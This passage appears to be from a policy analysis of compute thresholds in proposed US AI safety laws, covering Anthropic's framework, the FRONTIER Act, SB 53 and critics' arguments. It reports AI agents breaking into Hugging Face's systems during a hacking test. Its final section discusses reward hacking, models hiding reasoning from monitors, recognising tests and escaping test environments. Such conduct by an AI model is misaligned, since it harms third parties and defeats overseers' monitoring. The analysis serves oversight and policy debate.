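In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a rule of that kind in a framework for the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meet one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual budget for AI research and development above $1 billion. A university that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt, as would a start-up that trained the same model, spent $200 million a year on research and development and earned $100 million. A company that trained that model and earned $600 million a year from AI would be covered.

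The year before, Anthropic had backed SB 53, which set its threshold at 10^26. The company said the new tests reflected its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but gave no evidence for 10^25 in particular. It thought this amount might fall, and that it might then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities. It wanted a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

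The duties go well beyond SB 53's. Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would have to publish the results and, within six months of the law's enactment, bring in an outside evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's risk report. Anthropic also wanted some way to block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It offered several options, including one that would require an agency to go to court.

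Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that a crude proxy should trigger light duties, but here a lower compute threshold comes with heavier ones. That is easier to defend because the financial tests exclude developers who couldn't afford to comply, and because crossing 10^25 doesn't by itself stop anyone from releasing a model. Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a model poses a significant risk despite its safeguards.

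The compute test in this framework excludes hardly anyone who passes the financial tests. If computing has kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^25 operations now costs about $3 million to $6 million, which is very little for a company with $500 million in AI revenue. The compute test now mainly exempts large companies that build products on other people's models and never train a big one.

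Even that exemption is uncertain, because the framework refers to models "requiring" more than 10^25 training FLOP and doesn't specify who must have trained them. A company that adapts a large open model for its own product might be covered. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting only the computing power that the developer itself uses.

### A federal line that can only rise

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Their bill instead keeps SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in almost the same words, and like SB 53 it counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

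Every developer above 10^26 would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Heavier duties would depend on revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the past three years, would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

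Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would cover different companies. A start-up that spends $400 million a year on AI, has earned $60 million in three years, and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but exempt under Anthropic's framework. Anthropic's framework would cover a company with $10 billion in annual AI revenue whose biggest run used 9 × 10^25 operations, but that company would be entirely exempt from the FRONTIER Act.

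The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years, but would allow only increases. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold meant to mark danger, which the bill forbids. If evaluators found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could help terrorists, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law.

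Some opponents feared the opposite. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz wrote that the first analysis he had seen called the bill awful because a regulator "could move the thresholds", though it accepted that the bill wouldn't kill open-source AI. Under the bill's wording, any such move would release developers from duties. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier federal bill, introduced in September 2025, had the same 10^26 threshold and allowed changes in either direction, but only if Congress approved them by joint resolution.

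The 10^26 figure also limits the bill's strongest power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The bill defines a frontier model as one above 10^26 FLOP, so the Secretary couldn't suspend a smaller one, however dangerous. States might not be able to fill the gap either, since the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that SB 53 covers.

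| Rule or proposal | Compute line | Other test | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year, for heavier duties | A new state law |
| Trump's order, voluntary | None | Classified tests of cyber ability | The NSA's director decides |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research above $1 billion, a year | An agency reviews the criteria every year |
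| FRONTIER Act, proposed | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over three years, for heavier duties | Officials can only raise it |

In early September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Two other House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down their models. Whether the act covers a model depends partly on how much revenue the model has already earned. Mowshowitz supported the act but pointed out that a new model would start out uncovered, and that "Day one is the most dangerous day." A company knows a model's training compute before release, when the model hasn't yet earned any revenue.

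### Sacks's case against 10^25

Sacks, a venture capitalist, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using regulation to hold back competitors, since at least October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could help everyone.

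By September 2026 Sacks chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. When Amodei and Altman called for the industry to "pace the frontier", he replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability, and could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, in which he also told them to stop pretending they needed outside evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

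Anthropic turned its framework into a draft federal bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Someone then passed a version to the press. On 17 October Sacks responded with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

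Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and so could cover developers of less capable systems, who would find the costs harder to bear than rich laboratories would. The appeal was probably the essay described in InfoCity's Russian-language report *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026). In the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next flagship model by six weeks, and asked for compulsory pauses of 60 to 90 days between model generations.

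On the compute threshold alone, Sacks has a point, and Clark made the same one in 2024 about Europe's threshold. Kumar and Manning also forecast about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

Anthropic's test has a financial threshold as well as the 10^25 one. The law firm Baker Botts says in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the draft puts the June framework into legal form, and under that framework the duties would apply only to companies with $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget of $1 billion. Few companies that size would seem like start-ups to most people. Sacks's best defence is that he wrote "eventually". The dollar amounts would rise only with inflation, so if the AI industry keeps growing, more companies will pass them, and almost any of those companies could afford a run of 10^25. But that is an argument for raising the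 dollar amounts over time. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 wouldn't help much, since by the same estimate a run of that size now costs $30 million to $60 million.

Sacks's comparison with 10^27 depends on the first of the four claims behind a compute threshold, that more compute gives more capability. In 2024 many opponents of SB 1047 rejected that claim or called the threshold arbitrary. If the claim is weak, a model trained with 100 times less compute than the leaders may not be far behind them. Bommasani and colleagues listed DeepSeek's R1 as a frontier model despite its small training run. Sacks could instead base his case on market share, revenue growth and capability, the measures in his September post. A law based on those would look more like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, and Anthropic's financial tests are already a partial step in that direction.

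Sacks and Anthropic also want the threshold for different purposes. Anthropic wants to find models that might be dangerous, while Sacks wants the law to reach only the leaders, so they could disagree about 10^25 without either being wrong about AI.

### Complaints from the other side

People who wanted stricter rules disliked Anthropic's draft too, but for other reasons. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the four main criticisms he had seen, none of which was about the compute threshold. Critics said that the draft overrode too much state law, made it too hard to block a model, set the bar for catastrophe too high, and took too little account of that summer's incidents.

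Under the draft's bar for catastrophe, the government could seek to block a model only if it threatened, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Cimino said that Anthropic took these figures from California law. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, but caused far less harm than that. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argues that such an incident would therefore trigger nothing under the draft, and that any reasonable person would accept that OpenAI should have had to report it.

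Cimino had a partial answer, because the draft also requires a company to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which seems to describe the Hugging Face attack. But only companies covered by the law would have to report, so the compute threshold could still matter for the next incident.

### California reopens its definitions

In September, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford; and Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November.

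Random Lengths News reports that, under the new recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations go further than a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier, which required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. They concern what companies and models do, whatever the size of the training run.

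The recommendations are separate from the yearly review of its own definitions that SB 53 requires. The first report from the California Department of Technology is due by 1 January 2027. In early August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of such reports, showed none filed. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June, before Trump signed his order and more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

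The three practical considerations that the department must weigh under SB 53 all favour some compute threshold over a capability test. The department must also align with any definition in federal law, so far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. This would be a reason to stay at 10^26 if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, or to move to 10^25 if it passed a bill based on Anthropic's framework.

### "Most Claude models"

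On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the department and Congress a new reason to doubt the 10^26 threshold. He said that outsiders overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, also covers the conclusions he drew for regulation.

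McCandlish co-wrote Kaplan's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which gave compute thresholds much of their scientific basis. He still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. But he said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms, and that progress might speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single runs.

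If his figures are right, SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, exempts most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 from its main duties. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power wouldn't cover them either. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that it had been recommending 10^25 since June. He thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, and he considered that effect reasonable.

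He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. IT之家's report doesn't explain how he knew. The agents were OpenAI's, laboratories usually keep their training totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that he can't see other companies' data. If he is right, the rules would cover a similar attack only after two gaps were closed, because the models fell below the compute threshold and the damage fell below the harm threshold that Mowshowitz criticised.

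Sacks's figure of 10^27 and McCandlish's of less than 10^26 were published within a week of each other, and nobody independent has verified either one. They don't strictly conflict, because McCandlish was speaking about most of one company's models, including small and cheap ones, while Sacks meant leading models in general. A rival may have trained a model with 10^27 operations while Anthropic matched it with far fewer. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in July was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, half of Sacks's figure and five times McCandlish's upper limit.

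The choice of threshold depends a good deal on who is right about how much compute the leading models use. If all of them take around 10^27 operations to train, a threshold of 10^26 already covers them, and lowering it to 10^25 mostly adds models that trail them. If some of the best take 5 × 10^25, only the lower threshold covers those. McCandlish has said that some Claude models used far less than 10^26, which leaves open the possibility that a few used less than 10^25.

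Both men have an interest in the answer. Sacks invests in technology companies and has fought Anthropic over regulation for more than a year. Anthropic sells the models, and a claim to train them more cheaply than its rivals is good advertising, especially for a company that may soon go public. In October, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave it a 70 percent chance of doing so before the end of the year. Anthropic also has the most to gain if a federal law follows its draft. But McCandlish was disclosing something that companies prefer to hide and arguing for a rule that would cover more of his own company's models, which makes his figure somewhat more believable. An outsider would still need to know what Anthropic counted, because synthetic data and distillation, for instance, could make a big difference to the total.

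Even if he is right, lowering the threshold to 10^25 helps for only about two years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or about fifteen months if they improve sixfold.

### A limit on loss instead

On the same day, Jared Kaplan, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief scientist, argued against a different measure taken from scaling laws. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that the industry agree on a limit for pre-training loss, the prediction error that falls as developers scale up. He wanted it to act as a speed limit against unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Kaplan replied by publishing the loss curves of successive Claude models.

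Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's decision to share rare internal figures, but he said that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* also gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

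| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Scale still seems to help, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o in the table, but reasoning training added more than 15 points to a model with GPT-4o's loss. A compute threshold such as SB 53's has less of this problem, because the law counts the operations used in reinforcement learning. It still has the problem to the extent that reinforcement learning produces the same gain with fewer operations than pretraining.

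Kaplan warned that developers could manipulate a loss limit, and that such a limit might push them to rely even more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. He also reported that Anthropic's larger recent models had done better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. He acknowledged that these results are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

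Pachocki also worried about monitoring, and Kaplan conceded part of the argument. A model with stronger pre-training can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out where a monitor can read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan still thought that models used as monitors could catch particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as escaping a test environment, if developers made the monitors more capable in step with the models they watch.

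He proposed several measures instead of a single limit: capability scores taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. Developers and auditors could do all of this without counting operations, but a legislature would still have to decide which companies must admit the auditors. In June, Anthropic proposed deciding this with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a high financial threshold.
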